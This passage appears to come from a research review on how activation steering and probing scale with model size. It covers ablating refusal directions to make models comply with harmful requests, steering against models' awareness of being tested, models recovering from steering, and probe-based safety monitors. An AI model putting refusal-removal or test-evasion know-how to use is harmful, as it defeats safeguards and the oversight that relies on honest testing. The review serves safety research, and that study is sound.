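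λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains (1, 1) but not (1, −1). The restriction to non-negative weights matters because a negative weight would push against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and measuring how well ablating each one worked. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had at most 14 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the weakest directions were much less effective in the five-dimensional cone than in cones with fewer dimensions.

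Wollschläger and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B. At every size, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective as the cone's dimension increased, and the decline was fastest in the smaller models. Because the decline is gradual, the results can be used to rank the models but not to assign each size a definite number of refusal dimensions. The researchers suggest that wider models have room for more distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

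The smaller model's number of dimensions cannot be the limit, because five directions take up only 0.3% of them. A better version of the explanation is that the smaller model has fewer directions that can be removed without harming something else. The smaller model was also harder to affect. With the ordinary difference-in-means direction ablated, a judge model's score for harmful answers was 53% for the 1.5B Qwen model, 69% for the 3B and 7B models, and 76% for the 14B model. Part of that rise may reflect competence, if the judge scores weak answers lower. The rise does not occur in every model family, since Gemma 2 scored 79% at both 2B and 9B.

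The same experiments show that a search can easily miss a direction that exists. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the selection tests of Arditi and colleagues to every combination of layer and token in Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate passed.

Perpendicular directions are not always independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, a perpendicular one also became weaker in the activations of later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer considered. Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating any one of them.

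The evidence does not establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their condition concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, not how later layers use those directions. Two independent signals that contribute to a single decision, like the two coordinates in the example above, could also meet it, and removing both would also have more effect than removing one. The search was also biased towards similar directions, because the target answers used to train every direction came from models steered or ablated with the ordinary difference-in-means direction.

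### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The kinds included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person.

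The directions differed, and in Gemma the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs nearly perpendicular. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

Yet steering along almost any of the 11 made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the models refused. Gemma's refusals referred to its limitations as an AI when the direction came from questions that treat it as a person, and to ethics or safety when it came from requests for unqualified advice. The refusal rates in the main comparison are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because most were close to 100% at the steering strengths chosen, which would hide any differences. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and reported the same trade-off between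 refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The researchers found a possible explanation using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In Gemma and Llama, they ranked SAE features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features ranked highly for many kinds of refusal, while a long tail ranked highly for only one or a few and matched a particular style or domain, such as legal disclaimers. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of the same core and its own part of the tail.

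An example with three coordinates shows how this could work. Let the first coordinate be the shared core and the other two be the tails of two kinds of refusal, with directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction raises the core by the same amount, so both cause refusal. The effect of ablation on the core, however, depends on which direction is removed. Removing the first direction from an activation of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so half the core remains. Removing the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5) and eliminates the core.

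The ablation results follow this pattern. On a pool of harmful prompts, Joad and colleagues counted how many refusals turned into answers.

| Model | Best direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 73.5% | 87.1% |

A single direction can therefore still account for most refusal behavior, provided that the researcher computes it from a broad enough set of refusals. A narrow set of prompts could make a model appear to lack a general refusal direction. The general safety direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, including its finding that ablating this direction makes refusals on safety prompts collapse.

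All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where they think richer or more redundant circuitry might separate the directions.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how many directions refusal needs. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Control should improve as dimensions are added up to that number, then level off. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

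Wang and colleagues built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals that result from safety training, one dimension was enough and more added little. This is compatible with the five-dimensional cones, because steering dimensionality counts how many directions an intervention needs, while a cone describes the range of directions that would each work alone. Wang and colleagues also found that different extraction methods produced different single directions that controlled refusal comparably well.

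The subspaces that suppressed safety refusals did little against refusals in general contexts, where the models were instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fusion. Even five dimensions were not enough to control this behaviour. Ablation had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent.

The difference between one dimension and more than five may be partly due to method. Wang and colleagues extracted the safety subspaces from harmful and harmless requests, but the general ones from requests followed by refusing or helpful replies. They also ablated only the middle third of the layers by default, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated all of them. A model that declines because its instructions say so is following instructions, and may do so through mechanisms that serve many other purposes. Disabling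 these mechanisms would probably damage the model, as ablation did in Qwen.

Obedience to instructions would also explain why the system prompt protected the altered Llama 2 models. But this explanation doesn't fully fit the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests even when the model was instructed to decline them. Both of their models are too small to show whether instructed refusal becomes more robust with size.

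### Exceptions among the smallest models

In an informal replication posted on an online forum, removing a single direction suppressed refusal more in the larger Llama model than in the two smaller ones. We would expect the opposite if larger models had more complicated refusal mechanisms. With the best single direction removed, Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 80% of harmful requests, while Llama 3.2 1B complied with about 21% and Llama 3.2 3B with about 15%. On a larger set of prompts, the best single directions in the two small models produced about 25% compliance, and combining three to five directions raised this to about 37%.

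This is very weak evidence. One person ran the experiments, using one language model to write the prompts and another to score the answers. The directions came only from the last token of the prompt, but Arditi and colleagues found the best direction at an earlier token in both of their Llama 3 models, so the small models may have a good direction that the replication didn't test. The small models also come from a different release than the 8B model, so they may differ in training as well as size.

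Size alone cannot explain why the small Llama models differ, because the same replication reached about 90% compliance with one direction in Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, which also have between one and three billion parameters.

### Refusal training as a rival explanation

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the geometry of refusal in a model's activations to the refusals it was trained on. If nearly all of them begin with the same words, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in nearly the same direction, whereas varied openings should push them in more varied directions.

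Labunets measures this spread by stable rank. Let each row of a matrix M record how far one harmful prompt moves the activation from the harmless average. Then

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Suppose there are two prompts:

- The rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) have a stable rank of 18/18 = 1, and ablating the first coordinate removes everything.
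- The rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a stable rank of 18/9 = 2, and ablating one coordinate removes only half.
- The rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. They point in two directions, but ablating the first coordinate removes nine-tenths of the total.

Stable rank therefore indicates how much of the refusal signal a single direction can capture. Ordinary rank, which counts every direction no matter how weak, would be 2 in both the second and third cases.

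The link to training runs through the first word of the refusal. For a training example whose refusal begins with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector for that token and Wp is the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards w_r. When all the refusals begin with "I", they all share this push.

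Labunets proves that the stable rank of the matrix of first-token targets is the number of examples divided by the number that share the most common first token. If 100 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If 40 begin with "I", 30 with "Sorry" and 30 with "This", it is 100/40 = 2.5. If the refusals are split equally among four first tokens, it is 4.

This result concerns the training targets, and the diversity affects the layers where researchers find refusal directions only if it persists back through the network. Labunets proves a bound on how much each layer can change the stable rank, but the bound is too loose to show whether the diversity persists, so the case depends on experiments. If a layer stretches some directions twice as much as others, the bound allows the stable rank to rise or fall by a factor of four, and over ten such layers by a factor of about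 a million.

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with checkpoints from several stages of its training. Training on refusals would change the model's activations in ways that partly matched its actual refusal direction, and both the changes and the direction had a low stable rank. When Labunets fine-tuned the model on refusals with more varied openings, stable rank was higher and ablating a single difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal less. An intervention on several directions might still suppress refusal, so this result does not show that varied openings make refusal secure.

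The study of one 1B model shows that the geometry of refusal can change while the model's size stays fixed. This complicates every comparison described above, although the study does not directly test the effect of scale. In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, each family's typical refusals began with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The success of a single direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters may be due as much to this uniform wording as to anything that models of different sizes share.

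The Qwen 2.5 comparison is better evidence for an effect of size because all four models come from one developer and one release, but it would be convincing only if they had also been trained on the same refusals. A direct test would train several sizes of one model on the same refusal data, once with uniform openings and once with varied ones. If stable rank depended on the openings and barely on size, the 72B results would be a poor guide to a frontier model whose developer words refusals differently. They would be an even poorer guide to a reasoning model, which begins its response to a harmful request by deliberating rather than refusing.

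## Controlled comparisons: how strongly steering acts on larger models

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction induced refusal much less strongly in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B. But studies that steer several sizes of one model family have had mixed results on whether larger models generally respond less. Steering's effect shrank with size in Llama 2 and Olmo 3 but grew in Gemma 3 and Phi-3.

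### The Llama 2 curve

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models towards and away from refusal. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which is difference-in-means steering with matched pairs of examples. Each example is a question with two lettered answers. In one example, a user asks for help stealing money, and one answer declines while the other offers tips. For each layer, the researchers computed a vector that points from the complying answers to the refusing ones.

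They then added or subtracted each vector at its own layer, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of choosing the refusing answer moved. To the peak effects in the three models they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. At 7B the exponential term is 2.4 × 0.053 = 0.127, so y is about 0.21. It is about 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it.

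This is weak evidence for a scaling law. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points that fall and then level off, so no data remain to test its shape. The curve also gives an impossible value outside the measured range, a change in probability of 1.66 for a 1B model, when a probability cannot change by more than 1. It does not predict that steering will fail at frontier scale either. Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, and the curve gives a model with 1.5 trillion parameters the same 0.08 as the 70B model.

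The experiment also doesn't establish whether the larger model is harder to steer or was just steered less strongly. Ali and colleagues report no search over steering strength, and they list stronger vectors and injection at several layers as future work. If the 70B model's activations are larger in norm relative to the steering vector, the same procedure changes their direction less.

In Arditi and colleagues' results for the same three models, adding the refusal direction worked nearly as well at 70B as at 7B and least well at 13B, so the effect did not decline steadily with size. Their method differed in several ways, including how they chose the layer and counted refusals. But if a change of method can remove the trend, the trend is not a fixed property of the models. Llama 2 is also an old model family, and refusal is only one behaviour.

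### Steering against evaluation awareness

Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that steering against evaluation awareness was more effective in larger models. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it can make a safety test misleading if the model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use.

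They computed a vector from 204 prompts that ask whether the model knows it is being tested, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" answer. They then steered against this vector at a strength of 0.6, in the four layers where it best separated test prompts from real-world ones. They measured how often a model changed its classification of a prompt from "evaluation" to "deployment", using 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations. For comparison, they had a language model rewrite the prompts to resemble messages from real users.

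| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Changed by steering | Changed by rewriting | Changed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.61 | 17.5% | 46.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 15.5% | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 | 39.0% | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.70 | 23.5% | 59.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.73 | 41.0% | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 25.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |

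In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mini has about 4 billion parameters and Medium has 14 billion. Gemma 3 1B and 4B differ by only four prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance. The jump to 12B is much too large to be chance.

Singh and Chaudhary's explanation is that small models recognise tests by their format, while larger ones also have a more distinct concept of evaluation for the vector to act on. They asked the models to explain their classifications and had a 70B Llama model sort the explanations. Formatting or artificial-looking details appeared in 96% of Gemma 3 1B's explanations and 66% of the 12B model's. The share that recalled a known benchmark or inferred the prompt's purpose rose from 1.5% to 32.5%. An attribution method, which estimates how much each input token contributes to an answer, gave similar results for Phi-3. The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70%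 of the signal in Mini and about 45% in Medium. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer.

A simpler explanation for the weak result in Gemma 3 1B is that the vector separated the two kinds of prompt poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.61 at the best layer and closer to chance at the other three. But this doesn't explain the result in the 4B model, where the vector separated the prompts much better and steering changed no more answers than in the 1B model. The comparison also didn't include random vectors of the same length, so some of the changes may be ones that any added vector would cause.

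All six models are small or barely mid-sized. Singh and Chaudhary leave open whether the intervention works on frontier models, which may represent evaluation in a more distributed way.

### Pairs of models up to 32 billion parameters

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steered models of up to 32B parameters and controlled steering strength better. They used Qwen3 8B and 32B and Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and scaled each vector to the average length of the activations at its layer, so that a strength of 1 meant the same relative change in every model. They tried strengths from −1 to 1, steering one layer at a time.

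Unlike Singh and Chaudhary, they mainly measured whether steering could increase evaluation awareness. Their vector came from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then ran 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. Without steering, the average rating was close to zero.

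Steering raised the average by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Results for Qwen3 32B were irregular, and the model returned empty responses at many combinations of layer and steering strength. Comparing the two Qwen3 models therefore does not cleanly measure the effect of model size, although the empty responses suggest that steering at the same relative strength can disrupt a larger model more.

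The Olmo 3 pair is the better evidence because its developer published checkpoints from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues steered four stages of each model, and the 32B model's largest effect at any stage was smaller than the 7B model's peak effect at every stage. The gap is therefore not limited to one stage of post-training. However, they searched almost all of the 7B model's layers but only the middle of the 32B model (layers 22 to 40), so they may have missed a more responsive layer in the larger model.

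Training stage also changed the effect, in different ways at the two sizes. In the 7B model, the peak grew through successive stages. In the 32B model, it was highest before any post-training, fell after fine-tuning on example answers, and partly recovered in the final reasoning model. If two models differ in both size and training stage, a difference in how strongly steering affects them could therefore come from either.

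### How study design can reverse the trend

Some of the disagreement may come from the steering strength each study chose. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a study of 50 behaviours published under the title *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), found that trait expression first rises and then falls as steering strength increases. If the effect peaked at a strength of 1 in a small model and 2 in a large one, with equally high peaks, using 1 for both would make the large model look harder to steer, while using 2 would make it look easier. Singh and Chaudhary used one coefficient for all their models, without an equivalent of Heidari and colleagues' scaling.

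Layer selection can also favour one model over another. Ali and colleagues tried every layer, which gives a deeper model more chances to produce a high peak by luck. That bias would help the 70B model, so it cannot explain the decline they found. Singh and Chaudhary edited four layers in every model, which is 15% of the layers in Gemma 3 1B and 8% in Gemma 3 12B. The larger model responded more even though the edit covered a smaller share of its layers.

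The models' behaviour before steering matters because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 in two models. In a model that refuses with probability 0.90, the probability falls to 0.55, a change of 35 points. In one that refuses with probability 0.99, it falls to 0.93, a change of 6 points. The second model seems six times as resistant, although the effect on log-odds is the same. Ali and colleagues found a related asymmetry in all three Llama 2 models, where steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. They suggest that safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for an increase. Heidari and colleagues started at the other extreme, with models that almost never mentioned tests.

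The target behaviour may matter most. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering became more effective with size in Pythia, the open model family that Trott used to study attention heads. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect on the probability of a target word grew about 3.4-fold. Both levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. The growth in the measured effect is the more direct evidence, because the count of steerable concepts depends on a linear score that predicts steering success. Very small models may lack some of the concepts. If so, steering would improve as the concepts form, but it could still weaken at larger sizes for other reasons.

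### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Steering can also fail after it has begun to work. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model steered off-topic by a steering vector sometimes writes partway through its answer that it has made a mistake, then returns to the question while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

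The researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered each answer towards an SAE feature unrelated to the question. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100 and still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

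McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100, because weaker steering leaves little to correct and stronger steering produces gibberish. This calibration makes the initial disruption similar across models, so the experiment does not show whether larger models need stronger steering to disrupt them. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly started again.

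| Model | Steered layer | Relative depth | Responses with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | under 1% |

Each figure comes from more than 4,500 responses. The 70B model restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. More than 96% of its steered responses had no successful restart. The other models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. No restarts occurred in 7,892 responses without steering, so the vectors caused them. Vectors computed from Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts in the 70B model at a similar rate, 3.6%, so SAE features are not essential to the effect.

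McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Llama 3.3 70B is a later release than the 8B model, and training alone can change how often a model restarts. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not rise. The measure also misses cases where a model returns to the topic without announcing it.

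Steering depth is another confounder. About 47 layers follow the edit in the 70B model, compared with 13 in the 8B model, so the larger model has much more computation left to counteract it. The researchers settled on layer 33 for the 70B model after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries, even though the SAE came from layer 50. They also chose the more favourable of two layers for Gemma 2 27B. Steering the 70B model at about 60% of its depth would show how much of the gap remains.

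When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%, and recovered successfully in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. The effect was generally larger in larger models. The prompt may only make phrases such as "wait" more likely, so this doesn't establish that it activates an internal monitor.

To look for internal causes, the researchers compared the 70B model's activations on answers that matched their questions with its activations on answers shuffled among the questions, and identified 26 SAE features. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were similarly active did not reduce either rate. The 26 features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occur without them. About half of the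 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because removing the features cut successful recoveries only from about 12 responses to 9.

Two further experiments tested whether the model detects steering or only reacts to what it has written. In the prefilling experiment, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the 70B model continue from the beginning of an off-topic answer that steering had produced. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering active on the same questions, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes recovery harder.

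The matched-prefix experiment examined how the model stays on topic after a restart. Under steering, continuations scored 8.7 on average without a prefix and 30.4 when they followed relevant text from an unsteered answer. Text that followed the model's own restarts scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent relevant text explains roughly half of the improvement, and suggest that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction, internal mechanisms, or both. Selection may also explain part of the remainder, because the 447 restarts were all successful recoveries, which by definition improved on the first attempt, while the comparison texts were not selected for improvement.

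The study steered models towards irrelevant topics. Whether models would recover in the same way from steering towards honesty or against evaluation awareness is still an open question. If they did, recovery would protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it would also interfere with a developer's safety intervention.

### Will steering keep working?

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that developers should already be planning for single-vector steering to fail. Steering must be strong enough that the model doesn't ignore or recover from the vector, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. If models get better at recovering as they grow more capable, the minimum strength needed rises, and once it exceeds the maximum the model can tolerate, no strength works. The post considers steering against evaluation awareness especially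 vulnerable because such steering is meant to make a model believe something false.

Its author had Anthropic's model Claude run a small test on the Gemma 3 family. The question was what type of bird a caracara is, and the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between activations for "owl" and "hawk", and damage to other abilities was measured with five simple Python problems. Smaller models could be steered into answering "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave that answer. On two further questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without causing incoherence again narrowed with size.

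Several replies disputed what the test shows. One pointed out that it used the simplest form of steering, and that pushing a larger model's activations in a straight line may move them into a region the model never normally uses. Another commenter recommended steering at more layers. They had also tested a different method, which intervenes through the structure of the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models up to 12B and reported no clear limit. The author conceded that planting a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard case, and suggested that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits spread over more layers. If so, the narrowing window would be weak evidence about steering a model's tone or its readiness to refuse. The author still worried that safety would depend on researchers continually finding better methods as models grow.

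Singh and Chaudhary's results support the view that the task matters. In three of the same Gemma 3 models, steering against evaluation awareness worked best at 12B, although the post predicts that this application will fail. The model infers from uncertain clues whether a prompt is a test, and that inference may be easier to shift than its knowledge of a well-known fact. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

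*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures the usable steering range more carefully. For each of seven behaviours, Raj found the setting with the largest effect that kept losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit, then checked it on new data. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The forum test could not have detected losses this small, because each of its five coding problems is worth 20 points. The usable range varied between behaviours and between Raj's four models, even though all four have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a difference between two models of different sizes may not be due to size. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities that the three tests don't measure.

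Even where steering works, a prompt may work just as well. One reply cited an earlier benchmark in which adding vectors to activations did no better than a well-written prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing 23 methods on two models. No current activation-steering method balanced the intended effect against side effects better than prompting, although adjusting the steering strength did make strong effects possible. Singh and Chaudhary's figures suggest that the two approaches are better used together. Rewriting the prompt beat steering in all six of their models, though by only 1.5 points in Gemma 3 12B, and combining the two changed at least 63% of answers in every model.

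## Controlled comparisons: how well probes read safety-relevant states as models grow

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so there is no disturbance for the model to counteract. The evidence on model size is also more consistent for probes than for steering. When researchers train a new probe for each model and test it on data similar to its training data, probes are usually more accurate on larger models. Results are much less consistent when the test data differ from the training data, and some probes on large models do worse than guessing.

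### A scaling law for probe error

Safety teams usually have to train a probe to find out how accurate it will be. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether the model's size and the number of labelled examples could predict a probe's accuracy before it is trained.

Most public datasets were too easy to show a trend. On 14 of them, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.70. On half of those 14, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.90 after seeing just 32 labels. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label:

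- Truth judgement pairs a fact with a falsehood, such as that Bruce Darnell served in the US Army or in the Marine Corps.
- Sycophancy turns such claims into conversations in which a user makes the claim and the assistant agrees.
- Policy violation shows the same content beside a rule that it breaks and a rule that it doesn't.
- General harm pairs a harmful request with a harmless twin. One request asks which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin asks about stage money.
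- Jailbreak puts these requests inside text meant to talk a model into complying.
- Prompt injection hides them in material that an AI agent might read, such as an e-mail or a web page.

The researchers trained probes on 20 base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training, from five families and with up to 72 billion parameters. The number of labels ranged from 32 to one million, and each task had a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. One was a linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The other was a streaming probe, which reads all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. Wei and others had developed the streaming design earlier to monitor deployed models.

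Wu and Wei measure probe error, E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the streaming probe's error on truth judgement fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) to 0.056 in the largest (72B). The family's seven sizes lie close to the curve

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. The predicted error is 0.15 at 1B, and each doubling of size multiplies it by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. No model is more than 0.012 from the curve.

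Other families follow curves of the same form with different slopes. The table's last column gives the number of labels an 8B model's probe needs to get halfway from chance-level error to its lowest error.

| Family | Models | Largest model ÷ smallest | Error multiplier per doubling | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.79 | 440 |
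| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 | 1,200 |
| Olmo 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.93 | 510 |

A 32-fold increase in model size would cut the error by about three quarters at Qwen3.5's rate, but by less than a third at Ministral 3's.

Some of the slopes are uncertain because they were fitted to few models. Within Qwen2.5, slopes fitted to neighbouring pairs of sizes ranged from a 6% rise in error per doubling to a 33% fall. The slope became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest, so the estimates for Olmo 3 and Ministral 3 could change considerably if their developers released more sizes.

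How much the error falls with size also depends on the task. In Qwen2.5, each doubling in model size multiplied the error by 0.75 for general harm and sycophancy, but by 0.89 for policy violation, whose labels are probably the noisiest. Still, the fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both probe designs, which is a more consistent result than any steering study described above found.

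### How labels and size combine

With very few labels, even a probe on a large model can be close to guessing. For the streaming probe, Wu and Wei describe the combined effect of size and labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and B is about 3,400 for truth judgement in Qwen2.5. The first term is the lowest error that the model's size allows. The second is what remains of the distance between that error and 0.5, the error of a guess. Because D appears only in the product D√N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance.

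Take the 14B model, which has 14.8 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels. The lowest possible error is 0.15 × 14.8^(−0.22) = 0.083. The square root of 14.8 is 3.85, so D√N is about 38,500, and the uncovered share is 3,400/(3,400 + 38,500) = 0.081. The formula therefore gives

0.083 + (0.5 − 0.083) × 0.081 = 0.117

This looks about right, because the measured error reached 0.15 at 3,700 labels and 0.10 at 17,000. For the 7B model, the same calculation gives 0.14, but the measured error didn't fall to 0.15 until 16,000 labels. The formula underestimates the 7B model's error even though data from that model helped determine its constants.

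Wu and Wei also made a real forecast for this pair of models. They fitted the law to the 0.5B to 7B models, with at most 10,000 labels each, and used it to choose the more efficient model for reducing the error to 0.13. The law predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230. Multiplying labels by parameters (in billions) gives about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the law favoured the 14B model. The measurements confirmed this choice, although the 7B model needed more labels than predicted.

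Among 45 choices of this kind in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other, the laws correctly predicted the cheaper one in 33. The best rival rule, which is to move to a larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right in 26. Teams have this choice when any model can be probed, as in detecting harmful requests, but to find out whether a particular model is lying they have to probe that model.

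### Predicting the next size up

To test the size law, Wu and Wei fitted it to the three or more smallest models in a family, then predicted the next larger model's error at the largest number of labels. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of 72 cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest fitted models were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

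A miss of 0.02 is large when the error is 0.056. Neighbouring models also differ little, so even a crude method can come close. Wu and Wei checked this by counting how often a prediction was within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. Predictions of the whole learning curve, including small numbers of labels, were much worse, with only 47% within 0.02.

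Predictions across larger gaps in model size are more relevant to frontier models. The law was fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models, then used to predict probe errors for the 32B and 72B models, about 11 and 24 times the size of the largest model in the fit. With the most labels, 68% of 22 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 23% when assuming no change. Across whole learning curves, which include probes trained on fewer labels, only 39% of the law's predictions were that close. So a small-model study can forecast the accuracy of a large model's probe quite well, but it needs plenty of labels to do so.

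The laws can also help to choose a probe design. Fitted on models up to 14B, they predicted that the streaming probe would overtake the simple linear one at 9,300 labels on the 32B model, and it did so at 9,100. With a million labels, the streaming probe's advantage on truth judgement shrank from 0.08 at 0.5B to less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. The information seems easy enough to find in large models that a probe on one token does nearly as well as one that reads them all.

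A working monitor needs a fixed threshold, so Wu and Wei also refitted the laws to the share of positives a probe misses when it raises false alarms on 1% of negatives. The fit was about as good.

### What the law leaves open

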